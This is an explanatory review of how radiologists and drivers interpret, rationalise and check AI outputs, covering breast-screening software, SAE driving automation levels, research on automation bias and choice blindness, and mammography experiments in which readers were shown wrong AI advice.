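# How clinicians and drivers interpret, justify and check AI outputs in medical imaging and automated driving

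## What clinicians and drivers are asked to check

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, often use software that also interprets the image. Many new cars can steer and control their own speed while the driver sits at the wheel. Both radiologists and drivers must catch the system's errors. They fail either by accepting a wrong output and then finding reasons for it, or by rejecting a correct one. How many errors they can catch depends on what information the system gives them and when.

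### What imaging software gives a doctor

The simplest output is a mark on the image. qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in February 2026, draws boxes around suspicious regions (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Software for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) usually adds a score. ProFound AI, for example, shows a number from 0 to 100, and Transpara uses a scale that ends at 10, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026).

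Other programs assign each examination a category. Some use green, orange and red, and some use BI-RADS, the scale that radiologists themselves use. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines category 1 as negative, 2 as benign, 3 as probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer), 4 as suspicious (2% to 95%) and 5 as a chance of 95% or more. Category 3 usually leads to another scan in six months, while 4 and 5 call for a biopsy. Category 6 is for cancer that a biopsy has already proved. A radiologist who cannot yet decide can file the examination as incomplete and ask for more images.

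The newest AI output for clinicians to check is written text. In June, the imaging AI company Aidoc (2026) announced that First Read, its software for drafting chest X-ray reports, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which falls short of clearance. The radiologist keeps final approval of the report, according to Hall (2026). A draft is harder to check than a box on an image because the radiologist has to check each sentence and notice what the draft leaves out.

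Most of the detection and diagnosis tools that the FDA has authorised are for decision support, meaning they advise clinicians, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. The European Society of Breast Imaging also treats AI as advisory. Its recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) let radiologists accept or overrule the software without explaining the choice in the report.

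### Where the software enters the reading

Breast screening has the most developed arrangements for checking. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most other countries use two, and a panel arbitrates when they disagree, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The readers decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Software can act as a second reader, assist the doctor during reading, or sort cases.

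When software serves as the second reader of a mammogram, it replaces one of the two humans. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* evaluated one version of this on past mammograms. In that version, the software's reading counts only when it agrees with the first radiologist's, and a second human reads the mammogram whenever they disagree. This catches errors that only one of the two makes, but if both miss a cancer, nobody else checks the mammogram.

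*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the British GEMINI study, which kept both human readers and added the software afterwards. Two radiologists, and a third if they disagreed, decided whether to recall each woman without seeing the software's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the suspicious regions marked. The senior readers knew that their colleagues had passed a case the software had flagged.

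Software that works beside the doctor shows its marks during the ordinary reading, so the doctor may not have settled on an opinion when they appear. Schiaffino and colleagues illustrate the effect with two women whose mammograms 14 radiologists read with and without such software. One was 71 and had cancer. Four radiologists recalled her without the software, and 11 with it. The other was 62 and healthy, and recalls fell from 12 to seven with the software. These are hand-picked cases in which the software helped, but they show how much a score and an outline can change a group of specialists' decisions about the same images.

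A triage system determines how much human attention each case receives. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists saw AI marks only on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. In other schemes in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the software cleared the lowest-risk examinations without any human check. The share cleared this way ranged from 20% to 70%.

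"Triage" has a narrower meaning in American device regulation, where it refers to software that alerts doctors to scans that may be urgent. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw (2025), this software does not direct attention to a specific location in the image, so the doctor has to find the reason for the alert without its help.

### What the SAE levels ask of a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the standard vocabulary for automated driving in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. At Level 0 the car gives at most warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. Level 1 supports either steering or speed, and Level 2 supports both at once. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system can prompt the person to take over. A Level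 4 system never needs the person to take over but works only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system works without those limits.

SAE's levels describe the role each party should play and don't measure how well people supervise the car. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

In Level 2, or partial automation, the driver must "constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, according to SAE's public chart (2021). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, although it changes lanes and makes turns by itself and some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert,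 2026) reported that the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, following German complaints about the old name. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h provided that they keep watching. Mercedes sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which was reviewed as a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026). SAE has no such level, and the driver's duty is the same as in any other Level 2 car.

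Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) quotes an official who said that 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. Nobody selects or trains the drivers who supervise these systems. Tesla has advertised its system with a 93-year-old driver. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an injury lawyer's objection that slow reactions or poor sight make such drivers "a poor backup for the software".

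At Level 3 the driver may look away but must drive when the system requests it. This return to manual control is called a takeover, and the term also covers a Level 2 driver stepping in unprompted. Few Level 3 cars exist. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and let the driver read emails, and Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h. Both companies returned to Level 2 in early 2026, BMW because its system was costly and usable in few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Other carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. A fleet of Level 3 Arcfox cars had covered more than 150,000 km on Chinese roads by October, and BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). General Motors plans an eyes-off system for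 the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

A Level 3 driver does not check the car's driving from moment to moment, and the difficulty comes when the driver has to take over again. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a driver who pauses a film at the car's request, glances at some roadworks and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have complied with the request. A driver's gaze, understanding of the road, intention to act and ability to control the car recover at different speeds.

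### Terms for errors and for good checking

The research on both jobs shares a small vocabulary. Sensitivity and specificity come from medicine and need some stretching to fit a road.

| Term | Meaning | On a scan | On a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased cases that a reader or a machine calls diseased | Software marks 90 of 100 cancers | A car brakes for 90 of 100 real obstacles |
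| Specificity | The share of healthy cases that a reader or a machine calls healthy | Software leaves 95 of 100 healthy mammograms unmarked | A car drives normally past 95 of 100 harmless shadows |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | A radiologist passes over a tumour that has no mark | A driver fails to brake for a stalled lorry because the car gave no warning |
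| Commission error | Acting on the machine's wrong advice | A radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark | A driver approves the car's proposal to move into an occupied lane |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own observation | A radiologist drops her own well-founded doubt because the score is low | A driver sees a red light and assumes that the car will stop |
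| Appropriate reliance | Following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | A radiologist accepts the mark on a tumour and dismisses the one on a skin fold | A driver lets the car keep its lane and takes the wheel when it veers |

Doctors who check screening software can get far more practice at catching false alarms than at catching missed cancers. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical share of cancers in European screening at 0.5%, so 10,000 mammograms contain about 50. Suppose that software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 45 of the cancers and also about 500 of the 9,950 healthy women, so roughly one flag in twelve is a cancer. The five cancers that it misses lie among some 9,450 unflagged mammograms, so a doctor who wants to catch them must stay alert through about 1,900 correct outputs for each wrong one.

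Measured sensitivity and specificity depend heavily on the setting. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a reader study, in which doctors read a fixed set of past cases with known answers. Software raised their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. A specificity of 77% means recalling 23% of healthy women, whereas ordinary double reading recalled between 2% and 4% of all women in six of the European programmes that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. Reader studies often use sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, and no patient is waiting for the result. They are useful for comparing reading with and without the software, but they don't reliably show how often doctors err at work.

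### Rationalisation and justified deference

An error count does not show why a person accepted the machine's output. Suppose software marks a spot on a mammogram where there is no cancer. Two radiologists who had noticed nothing there agree with the mark and recall the woman. One agrees because she knows the software has a better record than she does on this kind of case. The other looks again, "sees" a lesion she had not seen before, and writes that its edge is irregular.

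Both made the same commission error. The radiologist who relied on the record was practising justified deference, which means following a machine because there is good evidence that it is more reliable than oneself on this kind of case. Her policy is sound even though it failed this time, and she would drop it if the record got worse. Her colleague's explanation is a rationalisation if the mark had already persuaded her before she thought of the irregular edge. Rationalisation means giving reasons for accepting or rejecting a machine's output that did not lead to that decision. People can rationalise right decisions as well as wrong ones, and a doctor can rationalise ignoring a mark just as easily as accepting it.

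In a single case, it is hard to tell whether a radiologist's reason came from the image or from the AI's mark. Marks are meant to draw the eye, and a radiologist who finds a real tumour under one has seen something she had overlooked. Her report would read the same whether she relied on the tumour's irregular edge or on the mark, and she may not know which it was, for psychological reasons that have their own literature. Experimenters can learn more by showing the same image with different advice. If radiologists describe the lesion only when it is marked, the image was not the source of their reason.

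Justified deference also differs from appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the person was right to follow the machine in each case. Someone who defers on good evidence will still sometimes follow the machine when it is wrong. Perfectly appropriate reliance would require knowing which outputs are wrong, and a person who knew that would have little need for the machine. A Level 2 driver has less room to defer than a radiologist, because the driver must keep watching even when there is strong evidence that the car brakes better than they do.

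### How the two jobs differ

The most obvious difference is that clinicians have more time to check than drivers do. In the reader study above, doctors took 146 seconds per case without the software and 149 with it. A radiologist can also compare older images, ask a colleague or file the examination as incomplete. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, and its driver cannot postpone the decision. Osmonbekov reports that when US regulators began investigating Teslas that ran red lights, one of their questions was whether drivers had "adequate time" to respond.

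A radiologist can also form a view before seeing the machine's output, if the clinic arranges the work that way. The first readers in GEMINI had to do this, but a doctor who reads with the marks already on screen may never do so. Drivers rarely get the chance, because the car's output is a movement that has already begun. BMW's system is a partial exception because it waits for the driver to confirm some lane changes with a glance. This puts the driver in a position closer to that of a doctor looking at a proposed mark.

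Errors are rare in both jobs, but researchers can easily count them only in imaging, where a mammogram is one case with one answer. A drive is continuous, and nobody labels each second as right or wrong, so the recorded driving errors are mostly those that ended in a crash or made somebody take over.

Radiologists and drivers both have difficulty finding out whether their judgment was right. A woman recalled after a mammogram has further tests, which reveal a false alarm fairly soon, but a missed cancer can stay hidden. Schiaffino and colleagues show the mammogram of a 66-year-old woman whom the original readers did not recall, although software run on the same images marked a mass. Doctors found a 6 mm invasive cancer there four months later, only because she had come in about an unrelated lump. Clinics that audit their results can pass such cases back to the radiologist. Drivers find out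 within seconds when they have trusted the car too much, but a driver who brakes early never learns whether the car would have stopped by itself.

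## Why people find reasons for a machine's answer

A radiologist who recalls a woman because of a mark on her mammogram can usually say what looked wrong in the image. Psychologists have doubted for nearly half a century that such explanations describe how people reach their judgements, though most of their experiments don't involve machines. Separately, engineers and psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits worked out why people supervise automation badly. Both lines of research are needed to explain how a doctor or driver could accept a wrong output and sincerely believe that the evidence supported it.

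### Reports about one's own judgement

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they give one that seems a plausible cause of such a judgement. The reason may be correct, but only because their general theory about what causes such judgements happens to fit the case.

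In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

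The review also describes a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew to be no help. Everyone in this group said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

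A third experiment is more like reading a scan. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other, with the same looks and accent in both. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had affected how they judged the traits. A radiologist could make the same mistake if a high AI score made the edge of a lesion look irregular to her and she then cited the edge as her reason for agreeing with the score.

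Nisbett and Wilson also tested where such reasons come from. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' accounts of their own reactions contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

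In the most famous of these experiments, which is also the easiest to dispute, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that the interviewer asked an impossible question, and that giving and defending an implausible answer may be a sensible response. Failing to report a cause also does not prove that a person has no access to it. The same caution applies in a clinic, where a doctor who simply followed the software may report a finding because the form has a field for one.

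Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately what influenced their judgments when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A coloured box on a mammogram is both, so a radiologist might correctly answer that it influenced her. She is less likely to notice that it changed how an edge looked to her. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* lists perception among the processes that introspection cannot reach, so a radiologist may partly reconstruct her reasons even when she reads without AI. Research on AI advice therefore has to measure how much more doctors reconstruct their reasons with the advice than without it.

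### Defending a choice one did not make

The experiments with word pairs and stockings show that, across a group, the reasons people give don't match the actual causes, but they rarely show which individuals gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the face that the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

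Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including every swap they identified or might have identified in later interviews raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had more time, but not when the faces were very different. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Participants explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman might say she liked the dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so the original choice still influenced their explanations. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), the same group presented the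 method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which no experimental programme had taken up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions.

The finding that people can give a fluent, specific reason for an answer that came from somewhere else carries over to radiologists, but these detection rates can't be used to estimate how often a radiologist would miss a wrong mark. Attractiveness has no correct answer. Johansson and colleagues also had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if the task had been to look for them, and radiologists are supposed to be looking for errors.

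### When invented reasons are useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, accepts that people invent reasons for their actions and argues that doing so often improves their later thinking. Rationalisation reverses the order of rational action, in which people use their beliefs and desires to work out what to do. A person who rationalises starts with the action, works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, and then adopts them. These beliefs may be true even though they did not cause the action, because the instincts, habits and social norms behind it contain information that the person has never put into words.

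Cushman's example is someone who recoils from a snake by instinct and then looks for a belief that would justify it. The inference roughly follows Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

"Snakes bite" and "snakes shoot crossbows" would both explain the recoil, so the first term on the right does not distinguish between them. The second term favors "snakes bite" because a biting animal is far more plausible than one that shoots a crossbow. The person ends up with a true and useful belief, even though it had nothing to do with why she jumped.

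Rationalisation works only if whatever produced the action was reliable. Cushman concedes that if people rationalised only their errors, those errors would spread into their beliefs. For example, someone who wants biscuits from the kitchen might walk into the living room by mistake and conclude that the biscuits must be there, adding a false belief to the original mistake.

The argument is stronger when a radiologist looks for reasons behind her own trained impression than when she looks for reasons behind a software flag. If a patch of tissue makes her uneasy before she can say why, working out what might justify the unease could give her a rule to reuse or teach to a trainee. Following software could also teach her something, if the software is right about the cases she learns from. But if only about one flag in twelve is a cancer, as in the screening example above, a radiologist who found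 a reason for every flag would be learning from healthy tissue about eleven times out of twelve.

A driver who brakes by habit and then realises that the van ahead was drifting has also learned something from her own reaction. The habit of not intervening is a less reliable guide. It forms over hundreds of uneventful trips, and the belief that would justify it, that the car can handle this junction, may be false at a junction where she needs to intervene. Cushman notes that habits are inflexible in this way, since a person who always switches on the light may do it in a room where a baby is asleep.

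Altay and Mercier (2020) find no evidence that rationalising leads to better decisions, and doubt that it does. They think people rationalise to protect their reputations because others hold them to account. If they are right, we should expect doctors to give more reasons when colleagues or courts will read them, whether or not those reasons help anyone interpret later scans.

Researchers also disagree about how much choosing something makes people like it more. Cushman cites an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, in which people who were tricked into thinking they had subliminally chosen one of two holiday destinations then liked that destination more. Stafford calculates that the average shift was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%, and finds shifts of 11% and 13% in two classic studies from the 1950s. Effects of this size could change whether a radiologist recalls a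 patient in a borderline case, because she has to turn a degree of suspicion into a yes-or-no decision, but they would not make her see a tumour in an obviously normal breast.

### Supervising a system that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, based on industrial plants and aircraft, of why a person who is supposed to check a machine would fail to gather independent evidence. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

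Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making people keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. A car that keeps making small steering corrections could hide a fault from its driver in this way.

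Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade without practice and a fault is likely to demand more skill than normal operation. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but a driver who has looked away from the road does not have that much time.

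Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no independent standard for checking its decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this checking an "impossible task". The objection is strongest when the machine is better than the person on every kind of case. If a radiologist and an imaging program make different mistakes, the radiologist can catch some of the program's errors even if the program is more accurate overall.

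Bainbridge's paper makes its argument with examples from industrial plants, which differ from both driving and radiology. A driver sees a changing road even when the car makes no errors, and a radiologist examines one image after another. But she also observed that people notice abnormalities in the things they look at as part of controlling the process themselves. That observation supports having radiologists read the image before they see the AI's answer. Faster and more reliable technology has not removed the problem, according to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can make the problem worse.

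How closely people watch also depends on how far they trust the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It should also be specific to each ability, so a driver should not trust her car in roadworks just because it keeps its lane well on the motorway. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counts the decision to accept an output and act on it as part of trust. On his account, two doctors with the same information may reasonably decide differently because their goals or tolerance for risk differ. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance is more useful for studying errors, since a tired radiologist may accept a mark she does not much trust.

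Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and gave attention a central role in both problems. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias produces both omission and commission errors, and depends partly on the same attentional processes. Both affect experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably remove them. In this account, people miss faults because they have too much else to do, as a radiologist with a long worklist might. Bainbridge's operator misses them because too little is happening, which could also happen to a driver on a motorway.

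Moving attention away from something that rarely fails is often sensible, especially when checking takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance worsened performance because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### From the machine's answer to the person's reason

Suppose software outlines a patch of overlapping tissue on a healthy woman's mammogram and gives it a high score. The outline first changes where the radiologist looks. She spends time on the patch, possibly at the expense of the rest of the image. If the software had outlined nothing, she might have searched the whole image less carefully and missed a tumour that the software had also missed.

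The score then affects how she interprets the patch. Overlapping tissue can resemble a mass, but a high score makes a mass more likely, so it is reasonable to give the score some weight. Economists have models of how much. But if the score also makes an ordinary edge look irregular, and she treats the edge as separate evidence, she counts the score twice and feels more certain than either the image or the software warrants.

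Finally, the radiologist needs a reason for her decision. Once she has settled on a mass, she thinks more easily of features that fit a mass than of features that fit overlapping tissue. Radiologists describe masses by shape, edge and density, so "irregular edge" is an obvious thing to write. It is also the kind of plausible cause Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to report. The same sequence can lead her to reject a correct mark. If she distrusts the software, she may glance at the patch, see harmless overlap and write that down.

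The car's behaviour influences a driver as the outline on a scan influences a clinician. If the car holds its speed as it approaches a stationary lorry, the driver may look at the road less, or assume the lorry is on the hard shoulder because the car is not braking. She has little time to think of reasons until afterwards, when she might say that the lane looked clear.

Each of the three steps has some support, but none of the experiments described so far followed one person through all of them, so the sequence is a hypothesis.

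### Telling rationalisation from deference

A radiologist may agree with a software's false mark without rationalising it. She may have made the same mistake independently, since tissue that fools the software can also fool a person, or she may have had a good reason to defer. To identify rationalisation, researchers need to know what she would have concluded without the mark and whether the reason she gives influenced her decision.

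The most direct way to learn whether an AI's advice changed a radiologist's judgement is to record her judgement before she sees the advice. Suppose she calls a mammogram normal, then sees the AI's mark and recalls the woman for further tests. A second look alone might have changed her mind, so some radiologists should read the mammogram twice without advice for comparison. Even then, a change of mind shows that the advice influenced her, not that she rationalised it, because the mark may have led her to a real abnormality.

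Gaze data can help show whether a clinician found her reason before or after deciding. If an eye tracker shows that she decided before looking at the edge she cites, or never looked at it closely, the edge is unlikely to have persuaded her. Looking at the edge before deciding is much weaker evidence that it did persuade her. Johansson and colleagues tracked participants' eyes in a computer version of their experiment. The participants looked at the faces both before and after choosing but still missed 63% of the swaps.

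A reason that cites something absent from the image is the clearest evidence of rationalisation in an individual case. If a radiologist describes calcium deposits where there are none, she cannot have got her reason from the image. But she may have misperceived it, so researchers also need to show that the advice made the error more likely. They need agreement on what the image contains as well, which is hardest to get for the ambiguous images where rationalisation is most likely. Johansson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by counting a reason as specific to one face only when all three raters agreed.

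Changing only the AI's advice avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can outline the same patch for every radiologist, so that they all look in the same place, and randomly show half of them a high score and half a low one. If the radiologists shown the high score describe irregular edges more often, the score has affected what they report seeing. The comparison shows an effect across the group, but not which radiologists would have described the edge differently with the other score. It also doesn't show whether the score changed what they saw or only how they described it.

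If a radiologist's deference to software is justified by its record, she should be able to say what that record is, and she should follow the software less when she learns that it does badly on dense breasts. Saying "the software is usually right" does not show that she followed it for that reason, since she may have thought of the reason afterwards.

Drivers can rarely state a judgement before the car acts, but their movements may reveal one. In a simulator, a driver might move her foot towards the brake, then stop when the car keeps going. This suggests that she saw the hazard but deferred to the car. If she later says she saw nothing to worry about, researchers have reason to doubt her account.

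## Experiments that show doctors wrong advice

AI errors are rare in clinics and often go unnoticed, so researchers studying how doctors respond to them collect or invent wrong outputs and mix them with correct ones. Most of these experiments use mammograms, and nearly all find that doctors do worse when the advice is wrong. Many did not test the same doctors without advice, so they cannot show how much of the difference the wrong advice caused.

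### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the AI a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

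The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% in the middle group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced group. The groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The most experienced group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so its figure is the least certain.

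The 60-point fall among the least experienced radiologists combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If these radiologists would have scored 60% unaided, correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have scored 75%, the figures are 5 and 55. Each radiologist also saw correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder. But they would have to be extremely hard for radiologists who usually get four in five right to get only one in five right unaided.

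Some of this deference was reasonable. Radiologists with under three years' experience had just watched the system get ten cases out of ten right, and may have concluded that it was better than they were. Ten cases are little evidence, but the researchers had arranged them to build trust. The score also gives all mistakes equal weight, so confusing categories 1 and 2, which both mean no cancer, counts as much as confusing 3 and 4, which can decide whether a woman has a biopsy.

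AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step. When radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they gave their own answer first, they abandoned a correct answer for the altered one in 61 of 180 (34%). Heat maps roughly halved both rates.

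Answering first therefore seems to have protected these radiologists very little, but the two rates measure different things. The first group might have made some of its mistakes without the advice, whereas every mistake counted in the second group replaced a correct answer, so the 34% is better evidence of harm.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Long before current AI, many clinics used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious parts of a mammogram. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, together with CAD's output. They chose the cases so that CAD was wrong on half of the cancers. The results were unexpected, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. This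 second group found more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest on those that CAD had failed to mark properly. Some of the difference may come from the readers themselves, since the two groups were made up of different people.

In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues studied which readers CAD had helped and which it had hindered. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best, according to a summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026).

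This result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects radiologists, although the two seem opposed. When the software misses a faint tumour, a strong reader who would have found it alone could now miss it, whereas a weak reader would have missed it anyway. Experience may help a radiologist reject a wrong category that the software displays, yet not protect her when the software marks nothing.

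Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with current software and eye tracking. Their ten readers worked in the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with software from the company Lunit, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

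The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the software had missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The additional misses were omission errors by people who had found many of the same tumours six weeks earlier. But specificity for healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39% with the software. The readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they had the software. If they had always obeyed it, they would have recalled all of these healthy women, and specificity would have fallen to zero.

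One explanation is that the readers paid attention to the scores as well as the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software had drawn three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on it without AI, and only two did so with AI. The researchers counted the software's marks as false alarms because they reached the display threshold, but a reader could reasonably find a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 reassuring. If so, the readers relied on the software in both groups, since a low score and a missing mark both suggested that there was no cancer.

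The mix of cases may also matter, because radiologists who expect many cancers recall more people. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared decisions from ordinary Swedish-style double reading with decisions on the same 758 examinations in a test where half the women had cancer.

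In ordinary screening, the radiologists' sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. In the test, these were 81% and 67% without AI, and 75% and 86% with AI whose threshold suited ordinary screening. The AI thus moved the radiologists part of the way back to their usual habits. With it, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23.

The readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have shifted in the same way. They also all did the unaided round first, so familiarity with the test could have made them less inclined to recall women in the second round. Either general shift would also lower sensitivity for the cancers the software had marked, whereas an effect of missing marks would not.

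Readers' eye movements changed much less than their sensitivity did. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports that these shorter fixations were on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Taib's comments in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) both place them on the false alarms.

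Taib interprets the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. That may be right, but an average over the whole image cannot show whether readers never looked at the tumour or looked at it and dismissed it. Where radiologists look may matter more than how much they look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. The same habit would make them more likely to miss a tumour in the areas they look at less.

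### When missed cancers outweigh the help

Software can make doctors worse on the cancers it misses and still help overall, because it marks far more cancers than it misses. Suppose that the software misses a share *m* of cancers, that doctors gain *g* points of sensitivity on the cancers it marks, and that they lose *l* points on those it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

g × (1 − m) − l × m

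which is positive only while *m* is smaller than g / (g + l). With Taib and colleagues' loss of 32 points and an illustrative gain of 5, the limit is 5/37, or about 13.5%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 50 had cancer and the software missed five. Doctors would find 2.25 more of the 45 marked cancers and 1.6 fewer of the five unmarked ones, a net gain of 0.65. If the software missed ten of the 50, doctors would find two more of the marked cancers and 3.2 fewer of the unmarked ones, a net loss of 1.2.

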